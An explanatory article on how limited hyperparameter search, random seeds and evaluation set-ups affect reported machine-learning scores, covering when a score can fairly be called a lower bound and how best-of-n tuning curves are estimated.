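# Limited hyperparameter search and the reliability of reported machine-learning results: what it means to call a score a lower bound

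## Hyperparameters, and why nearly every search is partial

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the size of the step it takes at each update. The numbers that training adjusts are the parameters, or weights. A model's score on a benchmark depends on both, and researchers almost never have the computing power to try every combination of hyperparameters, so they publish the best result they found in the time they had. Some researchers call such a result a lower bound, meaning roughly that more tuning could only have improved it. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know how people choose hyperparameters and why they stop searching.

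### The settings of one small model

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a language model with about 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and measures how badly it predicted each next token. That measure is the loss, and lower is better. The program then works out the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and updates every weight:

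new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is the multiplier in that line. If it is too large, the loss rises instead of falling, and if it is too small, the model is still poor when the run ends. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, describes it as often the most important hyperparameter, and says the best value is usually within a factor of two of the largest one that does not make training diverge. For the 300-million-parameter model, Kim and colleagues settled on a peak of 0.003. The learning rate climbs to that peak during a warm-up, here the first 1% of the run, and then declines to zero.

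Batch size is the amount of text used for each update, here 64 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally (768), and depth is how many layers process those numbers in turn (12). That makes six hyperparameters, and there are others, such as the number of passes over the data, the number of attention heads, and the constants inside the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates).

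Researchers can't sensibly choose these settings from the training data alone, because a wider network with no weight decay will nearly always fit that data more closely, even when it has begun to memorise it. As Kim and colleagues trained their model for more passes over the same 200 million tokens, its loss on unseen text fell and then rose.

Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set and compare hyperparameter settings on the validation set. They should use the test set only after making their choice, to estimate how the chosen model will do on new data. Bengio explains that the validation set cannot provide this estimate because a model's score is no longer unbiased on data that helped to select it. He suggests treating the tuning procedure and the training algorithm as one larger learning algorithm, with no hyperparameters left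 to set, whose performance the test set measures. On this view, a published score describes a method together with the search that its developers ran.

Papers often use the same data to choose settings and to report results. Kim and colleagues, for example, use the loss on one held-out set of 1,024 sequences, about four million tokens, for both. The resulting bias is probably small with that much text and a modest number of candidates, but it may not be small on a small benchmark with many candidates.

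### Ways of searching

A configuration is a choice of value for every hyperparameter. The search space is the set of configurations a search may try. A trial means training and scoring one configuration once, and the search budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, used for tuning.

In manual tuning, a person looks at the results so far and decides what to try next. A common practice is to change one hyperparameter at a time, starting from the best configuration found so far. In grid search, the researcher writes down a few values for each hyperparameter and the program trains every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Bengio gives the example of five hyperparameters with six values each, which makes 7,776 configurations.

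Random search draws each hyperparameter independently from a range, typically so that a value between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.01. It tends to beat a grid because it tests more values of each hyperparameter. A 25-run grid over learning rate and weight decay tests only five learning rates, while 25 random draws test 25. This helps because usually a few hyperparameters matter a lot and the rest hardly at all. Bengio reports that the learning rate always matters, but that the others that matter vary with the dataset and architecture. A random search also remains valid if some jobs crash or a researcher adds more trials.

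Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the finished trials, predicts the scores of untried configurations, and uses those predictions to help choose the next trial. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that Bayesian search beats random search on several benchmarks, but also that the standard versions do only about as well as random search when there are many hyperparameters.

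Early-stopping methods save compute differently, by abandoning bad trials partway. Successive halving gives every configuration the same small amount of training, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. Choosing how many configurations to start with is hard, because on a fixed budget more configurations mean less training for each. Hyperband, which Li and colleagues introduced, runs several versions of successive halving with different starting numbers, and by default keeps the best third at each round instead of the best half. Suppose a full run takes 81 units of compute. The most aggressive version starts 81 configurations on one unit each, then continues 27 of them to three units, nine to nine units, three to 27 units, and one to the full 81. The least aggressive trains five configurations to the end. Together, the five versions examine 143 configurations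 using about as much compute as 24 full runs. On their test problems, Li and colleagues found Hyperband between five and thirty times faster than popular Bayesian methods.

Early stopping relies on early results predicting final ones. When Kim and colleagues raised weight decay far above the usual value, the loss fell much more slowly at the start of training than in a run with low weight decay, but it dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower. An aggressive early-stopping search could well have discarded the best settings in the first round.

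These methods also differ in whether other researchers can repeat them. A paper can state a grid in one line. For random search, it must give the ranges, the distribution and the number of trials. Without the random seed, a second researcher will draw different configurations, but she will be running the same procedure. Bayesian search and Hyperband also run without human decisions once someone has set them up. Manual tuning is harder to repeat because each try depends on how the researcher interpreted the last one, and the same is true of a series of grids whose ranges someone adjusts between rounds. Bengio advises researchers to confine human decisions to the start, where a paper can report them. He concedes that people get very good at tuning by hand, and that a person watching the runs may notice bugs.

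People miss bugs too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It reports that the compiled code had silently ignored one setting for months before an AI agent system found the fault. Any trial that varied the setting during those months would not have measured its effect.

### What a complete search would cost

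A grid with five values for each of the small model's six hyperparameters has 5^6 = 15,625 configurations. Five values is a modest number, and Bengio says that three are too few even when the best of them is the middle one. The cost of running the full grid depends on the price of one run.

Small models can be cheap to train. METR reports that by March 2026 contestants had cut the training time of a 124-million-parameter model to 1.43 minutes on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. Renting such a machine costs about $24 an hour, according to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open code base for training small language models. The same code can train a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 in about two hours, for about $48. For quick experiments, its documentation recommends a smaller 12-layer model, which takes about five minutes to train.

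At the expensive end, the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. The estimate multiplies 246 million processor-hours by a rental price of about two dollars an hour. The number of hours is based largely on vague public statements, so the true cost could be quite different. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, still puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

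| Model | One run | 15,625 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 124-million-parameter contest model | $0.57 | about $9,000 |
| 12-layer test model | $2 | about $31,000 |
| GPT-2-grade model | $48 | $750,000 |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | $7.7 trillion |

On a single machine the GPT-2-grade grid would take more than three and a half years. For a model like Grok 4, a grid is infeasible, and so is nearly every other kind of search at full size. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research. Even the whole $5 billion would have bought only about ten runs at the price of Grok 4. Developers therefore have to run most of their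 experiments on smaller models, whose best settings may not carry over to the large one.

For models that train in a minute or two, as in the top row of the table, a complete search over those six hyperparameters and five values is feasible. But the list of things one could vary has no natural end. In the contest that METR studied, 36 contributors set 77 successive records over nearly two years and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. METR attributes about 21-fold of it to changes it rates as shallow or moderate, a class that includes plain tuning. One record came from halving a cap on the model's output scores. The size of the search budget is unknown because failed attempts were not publicly documented.

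Smarter search methods do not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues note that random search will eventually reach the best configuration, but that the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, as it does for Bayesian search unless the problem has some helpful structure.

### Tuning by rule of thumb

Most people tune heuristically, choosing settings by experience, copied defaults or a few manual tries. Typically they fix the architecture early, often to match an earlier model, take the optimiser's constants and the weight decay from a well-known paper, and use whatever tuning budget they have on the learning rate. This focus is reasonable. Bengio recommends tuning the learning rate if there is time to tune only one hyperparameter, and suggests starting high and dividing by three until training stops diverging.

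In *nanochat*, the user picks the depth, and formulas set the width, the learning rate, the weight decay and the other hyperparameters. The documentation describes the results as optimal, but the project's own leaderboard is a reason for caution. In February 2026, Karpathy cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.91 to 2.76 hours with an entry whose listed change is a larger batch size.

Copied defaults can be much further off than that. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1 because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper did so in 2020. Kim and colleagues found that their 300-million-parameter model did best at 1.6, and their two larger models at 3.2, more than thirty times the default. When they tuned the learning rate and number of passes but left weight decay at 0.1, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. Once they tuned weight decay as well, the larger model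 did better. They were training on very little text for the size of the models, where memorisation is the main danger, and the best weight decay fell as the amount of text grew.

Their own search was careful by the standards of the field but still partial. They judged that a full grid would take too much compute, so they started from a best guess, trained every configuration one step away from it, moved to the best of these, and stopped when no single step helped. That procedure finds the overall best configuration only if the loss is well behaved, with no better region that can be reached only by passing through worse configurations. They say they saw no counterexample in early experiments. They searched over three hyperparameters and left most of the others at standard values. They also capped the learning rate at 0.003, and the best value they found for the 300-million-parameter model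 was exactly that cap. Bengio recommends searching beyond the range when the best value falls on its border.

### Seeds

Two runs of the same configuration rarely give the same score. Training starts from random weights and processes the text in shuffled order, and both depend on the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. The loss of a neural network has many low points, so runs with different seeds can end in different ones.

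Bengio thought the random seed usually has only a slight effect. He advised ignoring it for most of a search and then, if compute allows, running five to ten seeds for the few best configurations to gain a little more performance. Keeping the best of ten seeds is itself a small search. But models that differ only in their seed can learn different things. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of three such models, the combination had a lower loss than they had predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

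They also checked how much that prediction for unlimited size depended on the seed, and across three seeds it moved by at most 0.02. That is small beside a loss of 3.43, but less so beside the gain from making the model about ten times larger, which was less than 0.1 with the standard weight decay. The 0.02 is only a rough guide because it describes a fitted curve and not a single run, but a 0.02 gap between two configurations, each trained once, could easily come from the seed.

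The remedy is to train each configuration several times and compare the averages. Using three seeds per configuration would increase the 15,625 trials to 46,875. A researcher who follows Bengio's advice runs each configuration only once during the search, so part of the winner's lead may be luck.

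## What "lower bound" claims, and when the claim holds

A researcher who reports a score of 78 as a lower bound is claiming that the same kind of model would score at least 78 with better settings, though nobody has measured those scores. Part of that claim is true by definition, and the rest depends on how she got the 78.

### The inequality

A model family is a method or architecture considered across all its possible configurations. For a configuration c, write μ(c) for its expected score, meaning the average it would get over many training runs with different seeds and an unlimited supply of test data. The best attainable score, S, is the expected score of the family at its best configuration, with the training data and training compute fixed. So for every configuration c in the family,

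μ(c) ≤ S

The inequality holds because S is a maximum, and nothing in a set exceeds the set's maximum. It requires no theory of neural networks and holds even for terrible configurations. When lower numbers are better, as with loss, the inequality reverses, and an untuned loss is an upper bound on the best attainable loss.

On small problems, researchers can run the whole grid and measure how far a partial search falls short of it. *ExaTune* (2026) compares complete grids with searches that tried a small fraction of them. On a housing dataset, the full grid reached a score of 0.8477, random search over 0.19% of the grid reached 0.8452, and Hyperband reached 0.8474. On the Titanic passenger dataset, with 0.09% of the grid, random search fell short of the full grid by 0.0053 and Hyperband by 0.0015. Even 0.8477 is only a lower bound for the model family, because a grid leaves out the values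 between its points. These models are small and take little compute to train, so the results are weak evidence that partial searches come as close on large neural networks.

The inequality doesn't specify how far the reported score is below S. The score of a model that guesses at random is also a lower bound on S, but a useless one. Calling a score a lower bound is informative only if the reader has some other reason to think the search came close to S.

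The claim also depends on what the researcher counts as the family. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a benchmark of optimisers, points out that the boundary between tunable hyperparameters and fixed design choices is fuzzy. If she treats the number of layers as fixed at 12, her score is a lower bound on the score of the best 12-layer model of its kind. It is also a lower bound on the score of the best model of any depth, but probably a looser one.

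### From an expected score to a published one

A published score R measures μ(c) and can come out too high. If R exceeds μ(c) by more than the gap between μ(c) and S, then R is above S and the "lower bound" is false. Three conditions help prevent this.

The test data must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to choose the configuration. *When to Call an LLM* (2026), which is about recognising emotions in conversation, shows what can happen otherwise. The researchers ran a 20-trial search on each dataset, training on 70% of the training data and scoring on the other 30%. On IEMOCAP, the best configuration scored 0.6288 on that 30% and 0.5980 on the test set. The original untuned configuration had scored 0.5945 on the test set, so the apparent gain from tuning was 3.4 points using the search score, but only about a third of a point using the test score.

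The researchers attribute this to the search overfitting its validation data. Some of the difference may also come from the test set being harder, since 0.6288 and 0.5945 were measured on different data. Either way, the search would not have justified calling 0.6288 a lower bound on the test-set score, though the claim might still be true if some untried configuration does that well.

The score should also be an average over seeds. Suppose the best configuration in a family has an expected score of 80, and individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of those runs will score above 80. If a researcher trains the configuration ten times and reports the best run, the reported score will exceed 80 more than 99.9% of the time, typically by about 0.8.

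Averaging reduces the overshoot but doesn't remove it, so a careful claim subtracts a margin. If five new runs average 80.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22. The usual one-sided 95% margin for five runs is 2.13 standard errors, or 0.48, so these runs support the claim that S is at least 79.6. The five runs have to come after the configuration is chosen, because otherwise the average still includes the luck that helped that configuration score best.

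Seed effects of this kind occur in practice. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* reports that tuning sometimes picked "lucky" seeds that did worse when the researchers averaged over several runs. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) compares versions of an architecture at 123 million parameters. One seed gave one version its best result and the other its worst. A lead that had held across 30 checkpoints turned out to be specific to that pair of runs, and the paper concludes that showing which version is better, if either, would take many more seeds.

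The last condition is that the data and training compute match those in the definition of S. If S is the best score achievable with at most a certain amount of compute, a score reached with less compute is still a lower bound on S, but a score reached with more may not be.

People can disagree about whether a search was incomplete because they have different compute limits in mind. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), the winning configurations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, clustered at the longest training run allowed, 141,000 steps, while the best learning rates, weight decays and momentum values were mostly well inside their ranges. The paper takes the clustering as a sign that the optimum lies above the cap. That is right if the family includes longer runs. If 141,000 steps is the compute budget, longer runs are outside the family, and the clustering doesn't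 show that the search missed anything.

### Proved lower bounds

Theorists use "lower bound" for a much stronger claim, a limit that applies to every algorithm of a given kind. *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization* (2024) studies algorithms that must match a perfectly tuned optimiser when given only rough hints about the right settings. It discusses work by Carmon and Hinder on the "price of adaptivity", the smallest factor by which any such algorithm must fall behind the tuned one. A theorem in the paper shows that, in one setting, no such algorithm can keep this factor polylogarithmic, so that it grows only very slowly.

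A theorem of this kind gives a lower bound on how much any algorithm must lose, including algorithms that nobody has invented. An untuned benchmark score covers one configuration, and by itself it doesn't show how much a better search would gain.

### Why two lower bounds do not rank two methods

Suppose method A scores 80 and method B scores 78, and both scores meet all the conditions above. Then A's best attainable score is at least 80 and B's is at least 78. The best attainable scores could be 81 for A and 79 for B, or 81 for A and 84 for B.

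Writing g for the distance between a method's score and its best attainable score makes the dependence explicit:

S(A) − S(B) = (80 − 78) + (g(A) − g(B))

If A's reported score is two points higher than B's, B is still the better method whenever full tuning would raise its score by over two points more than it would raise A's. To conclude that A is better, a researcher needs a lower bound on A's best score and an upper bound on B's. Scoring individual configurations of B, however many, can't strictly provide that upper bound.

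Giving both methods the same number of trials does not make the gaps equal. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) tested 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on the AlgoPerf benchmark, with three to seven tunable hyperparameters per algorithm. It notes that a finite budget naturally puts algorithms with more hyperparameters at a greater disadvantage. The gap is also likely to be large for a baseline whose score was copied from an old table. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026), an apparent gain of 9.0 points over a stored baseline became a loss of 3.9 once the researchers retrained the baseline.

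Sometimes we can rank the best attainable scores of two methods without running either. Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one, so it becomes plain gradient descent when that fraction is zero. Every configuration of the plain method is therefore also a configuration of the momentum method, and the momentum method's best attainable score can't be lower. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) calls this an inclusion relationship, and its experiments agreed with the predicted order when the researchers selected for lowest training loss. A table in which plain gradient descent clearly beats momentum is evidence that momentum was under-tuned.

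Most pairs of methods have no such relationship, and then the practical option is to search for better settings of B and find none. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a way of training language models to reason, does this in part. To check that its gains did not come from a badly chosen learning rate, the researchers tried six learning rates on two competing methods, one of them the strongest baseline. None raised either method above about 35% accuracy, well below the new method, and the original rate was already the best or tied for best.

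That makes one explanation of the gap much less likely. But the sweep used one task and one seed and held every other hyperparameter fixed, so it doesn't give an upper bound on the baselines. An untried combination of settings could easily raise a baseline's score by one point but is much less likely to raise it by twenty, so this matters more when the lead is small.

Two scores can support the weaker claim that A came out ahead with these search spaces and this budget. This claim is about each method together with its search, in line with Bengio's suggestion, and it is often what a practitioner with the same budget wants to know. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) raises the harder question of whether a new method improved the model or only its hyperparameters.

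### "The method does not help"

Negative results have the same problem. Suppose a baseline scores 80, and a researcher adds a new component and gets 79. She has shown that the component lowers the score at these settings. She has not shown that the component does not help, because that would mean no configuration with it beats the baseline, and 79 is only a lower bound on what the model can score with the component.

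This matters most when she keeps the baseline's settings, which people chose for a model without the component. Kim and colleagues saw this with their largest language model, whose extra size helped only after they tuned weight decay.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide to tuning, sorts hyperparameters into types. In an experiment on whether more hidden layers lower the validation error, the number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, which the researcher has to tune separately for each number of layers. The rest are fixed, and fixed hyperparameters "create caveats for any conclusions you draw from the experiments". An honest report of a negative result therefore names the hyperparameters that stayed fixed.

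*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), which tests model components suggested by theories of consciousness, describes its hyperparameter search as a "limited manual search". The researchers tried three learning rates on a single seed, kept 0.001 for every later experiment, and used no grid, random or Bayesian search. They explain that they were testing hypotheses about architecture, not trying to maximise benchmark scores. That is a good reason not to chase a high score but a poor reason to use one learning rate throughout, because measuring the effect of removing a component means comparing two architectures, and their best learning rates may differ.

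### What papers bound in practice

Teams that skipped tuning often say so in their limitations section, sometimes without the words "lower bound". *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Góngora, Sastre and colleagues, 2025) describes a team's entries in a competition to classify AI tutors' replies, for instance by whether a reply identifies the student's mistake. The team used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, to represent labs with little computing power. Their best entries scored 6.46 to 13.13 points below the winners on the main measure, an F1 score out of 100. They did no systematic tuning because they lacked the hardware and time, and they say that better hyperparameters and more training data "could have made the performance gaps a bit smaller".

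This is a reasonable and suitably modest statement about their own models. In the first track they scored 65.35 against the winner's 71.81, so the best attainable score of their small models is probably at least 65.35 and the distance to that winning entry at most 6.46. But more training data would change S itself, so the sentence combines a gap due to tuning with a gap due to data. The 65.35 was also the best of five entries on the test set, so it may be slightly too high.

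The winning score is also a lower bound, so the competition does not establish how far the best small models are from the best large ones. The true distance could be more than 6.46.

Limited tuning can greatly understate one measurement while barely affecting another. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports how much training compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. The researchers made few adjustments between architectures and mostly used suggested settings. Many models reached AlexNet's accuracy on exactly the 31st pass over the data, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often increased measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The original efficiency figures were therefore often loose lower bounds.

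A result can also be reported as an upper bound. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian-first language models for which the highest learning rate gave the lowest loss in short test runs. The production runs were more than five times as long, and the lower learning rates were already recovering part of the early difference. The developers therefore treated the advantage as an "upper bound on its likely benefit" in the full run.

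The bound is on the difference between two settings, and it assumes that the difference will keep shrinking. The definitions don't guarantee this. Kim and colleagues' high weight decay, for example, helped only late in training, so an early measurement would have badly underrated it.

### Testing finished models

After training, the weights are fixed, but a tester still chooses the prompt, the tools the model may use, the token limit, the number of attempts, and the harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of its actions. Each combination of these choices is a configuration, and S is now the best score the model could get under any configuration. The inequality is the same, and so is the difficulty, because nobody tries more than a tiny fraction of the configurations.

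*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) lists leaderboard scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 28.3%, 29.8% and 35.5% with three different harnesses. It scored 40.0% with the paper's own optimised harness, but on a subset of 15 tasks, so that score should not be ranked with the others.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the token budget more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, five times per task in each of two conditions. They also used existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submissions per attempt, and let the model summarise its earlier work when its context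 window was nearly full. The model was told whether each submission was correct in only one of the two conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
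| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied between models by over 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues call their results "a conservative lower bound" on what broadly reproducible methods of this kind can achieve. This is right in the sense that they used simple techniques and a single harness, and cleverer techniques might score higher. But they also gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The results are therefore a conservative estimate of how often a model can reach a right answer when something is available to check each attempt, but not a lower bound on how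 often a user who asks once will get one.

The HealthBench row shows that a score can level off as token spending increases and still be below its ceiling. Spending more than the usual number of tokens gained almost nothing, but allowing repeated submissions added 14.2 points over the first submission. Splitting the full budget across ten independent attempts and keeping the best raised the score from 0.501 to 0.784.

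An underestimate does little harm to a claim that a model can do a task. If the model succeeded with a poor prompt and few tokens, a better set-up is unlikely to make the claim false. The tester must still rule out luck, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if it succeeded in at least two separate attempts. It is harder to show that a model cannot do a task, because a failed test covers only one of the possible set-ups. On Terminal-Bench, in the condition without feedback, about a third of attempts ended because the tokens ran out, so a low score there could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it needed more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues note that this matters particularly for evaluations that inform safety decisions.

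### The 2026 audit of academic evaluations

For papers about "AI" in general, the family includes every available model, so a test of one older model gives a lower bound on what AI can do, possibly a very loose one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common it is to test older models. They collected 112,303 OpenAlex records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

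Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the frontier, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, the average jump between major generations of a model was estimated at about 12 points.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date, and for the others Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if the assumed delay is zero and 3.83 if it is a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than average in other ways, so 3.52 is probably not the right figure for the whole literature either.

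They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than the models tested, and that the share is rising. Of the full texts that evaluate models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether it was on. For the rest, a reader can't tell which part of the space the test covered.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations and say they do not know whether any particular result would change with a stronger model. One of their findings is also a reason for caution. If weak models were producing many of the field's negative conclusions, we would expect papers with negative conclusions to be further behind the frontier than those with positive ones. Their main analysis found no such difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval that included zero.

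## The best of n trials: how a reported score depends on the search budget

Papers print a score of 80 the same way whether it was the best of five trials or of five hundred. The number of trials matters to anyone repeating the work, because someone who runs only five will usually do worse than the best of five hundred. It also matters for reading the score as a lower bound, because the longer search has probably come closer to the best attainable score. For random search, a researcher can use basic probability to estimate, from trials she has already run, how the best score depends on the number of trials.

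### The distribution of the best score

Suppose she draws configurations independently at random from a fixed search space and scores each one on the validation set. Write V for the score of one such trial, and P(V ≤ v) for the probability that it comes out at v or lower. The best of n trials is at most v only when every one of them is at most v. Because the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

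P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)^n

If 60% of random configurations score 75 or lower, the best of n independent trials has a 0.6ⁿ chance of scoring 75 or lower. That chance is 60% for one trial, 36% for two, and about 8% for five. The same calculation works for any distribution of scores and any number of hyperparameters.

The average comes from the same formula. The best score equals v when it is at most v but not below v, so its probability is the difference between two such powers. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best of n trials:

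E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that papers report this quantity, which they called expected validation performance, for every n up to the number of trials run. Plotted against n, it forms a tuning curve, which shows how the expected best score changes with the number of trials. Computing it requires no extra training because it uses trials the researcher has already run.

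In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) ran 256 random trials of a neural network that told tall rectangles from wide ones. They then treated the trials as 32 separate searches of eight, or 64 searches of four, and plotted the spread of best scores at each search length. The plot helps anyone trying to reproduce the result. If the first four random trials all score below 70%, they write, the hyperparameters are probably not the cause.

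### Five scores, three estimates

P(V ≤ v) is unknown, so *Show Your Work* estimates it as the fraction of observed trials that scored v or lower. If five trials have validation scores of 70, 74, 75, 78 and 80, the estimated score for a single trial is their mean, 75.4. For the best of two trials, the formula gives a weighted average of the five scores. The weight of 78 is (4/5)² − (3/5)² = 7/25, because four of the five trials scored 78 or lower and three scored below 78. From lowest to highest score, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the estimate is 77.3.

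A more literal method is to list every pair of distinct trials and average the better score from each. The better score is 80 in four of the ten pairs, 78 in three, 75 in two and 74 in one, which gives an average of 77.8.

The half-point difference comes from repeated trials. The 2019 formula is equivalent to averaging over all 25 ordered pairs of trials, including the five that pair a trial with itself. Those five are really searches of one trial, so they lower the average.

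In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in general that the 2019 formula underestimates, on average, the expected best of two or more trials unless all the scores are identical. Averaging over sets of n distinct trials avoids this bias, because any n of a researcher's independent trials are themselves a random search of length n. Tang and colleagues also found an error in the 2019 paper's printed formula, which computes the fractions from only the first n trials. For the first two scores above, the printed formula would give 73. The published code uses all the trials, so the error was only in the notation.

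Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied with a comparison of three estimators. The new one allows repeats but ignores order, so that 74 paired with 80 counts once and not twice. For the five scores, the estimates are:

| Trials | 2019 formula (repeats, ordered) | Distinct trials only | Repeats, order ignored |
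|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

An estimator's bias is how far off it is on average, and its variance measures how much its estimates change from one search to the next. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. Dodge and colleagues simulated 10,000 searches, each with 30 trials drawn from a known distribution, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance. The new estimator had the lowest variance but the largest bias. The 2019 formula was between the two in both bias and variance, and had the lowest mean squared error.

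They then asked how often each estimator would pick the wrong model. They ran 100 random trials each of a convolutional neural network and a simpler linear model, both of which rated film-review sentences from very negative to very positive. The network did better on the full data, so they treated it as the better model. Then they repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 trials of each and compared the estimates. The unbiased estimator favoured the linear model more often than the other two did.

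The bottom row of the table suggests why. When n equals the number of trials run, the only set of n distinct trials is the whole search, so the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which can come from one lucky run. The 2019 formula also gives weight to lower scores. Most papers compare the highest score from each search, so the result counts against ordinary practice as well as against one estimator. But it rests on a single pair of models. The paper's appendix also lists a best accuracy of 42.7 for the linear model and 41.3 for the network, which is hard to reconcile with the network being ahead at every budget.

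Bias can still reverse a comparison. Tang and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to real results for two document classifiers, a simple feed-forward network and an LSTM, which reads text word by word, so that they knew the true tuning curves. With searches of 25 trials, the 2019 formula on average put the simple network ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, when the LSTM was truly ahead. The LSTM's scores were much more spread out, which probably explains the reversal, because counting a trial twice lowers the estimate more when the scores differ a lot. If two models have similar spreads, the bias lowers both curves by a similar amount and mostly cancels.

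With many trials, the choice hardly matters. At 100 trials per model, Dodge and colleagues found the three curves very similar. They recommend the 2019 formula, which seems reasonable for comparing models after a short search. A researcher who wants an unbiased curve for one model can use distinct trials instead, at budgets well below the number of trials she ran.

### How much one search can mislead

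The choice of estimator matters less than which trials the search happens to draw. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, returned to the two document classifiers and drew 25 trials of each. The LSTM overtook the simple network after 20 trials under the 2019 formula and after 13 under the unbiased one. On a second sample of 25 trials, the LSTM never overtook the simple network under either formula.

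*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) reports five separate batches of 16 random trials, all from the same 32 possible configurations, with ten minutes of training per trial. The best loss in each batch ranged from 1.0897 to 1.0922. Three configurations won, two of them twice with a different loss each time, so noise between runs accounts for part of the spread. A more deliberate, greedy search had reached 1.0903. Two of the five random batches beat it, so a comparison using only one batch could have favored either method. These differences are tiny, but papers do rank methods on such margins.

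The usual way to put error bars on such an estimate is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies. It fails here because resampling can never produce a score above the best one observed, while a new search could. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues with 50 trials, 95% intervals for budgets of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

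Lourie and colleagues avoid this problem by first putting upper and lower limits on P(V ≤ v), using known results about how far the ranked scores in a sample can stray from the true distribution. Raising those limits to the power n gives limits on the distribution of the best of n scores, and so a band around the whole tuning curve. They recommend the median curve over the mean because half of all searches do better than the median, and because a tiny chance of an extreme score can make limits on the mean very wide. When scores vary continuously, an 80% band contains the entire true median curve exactly 80% of the time.

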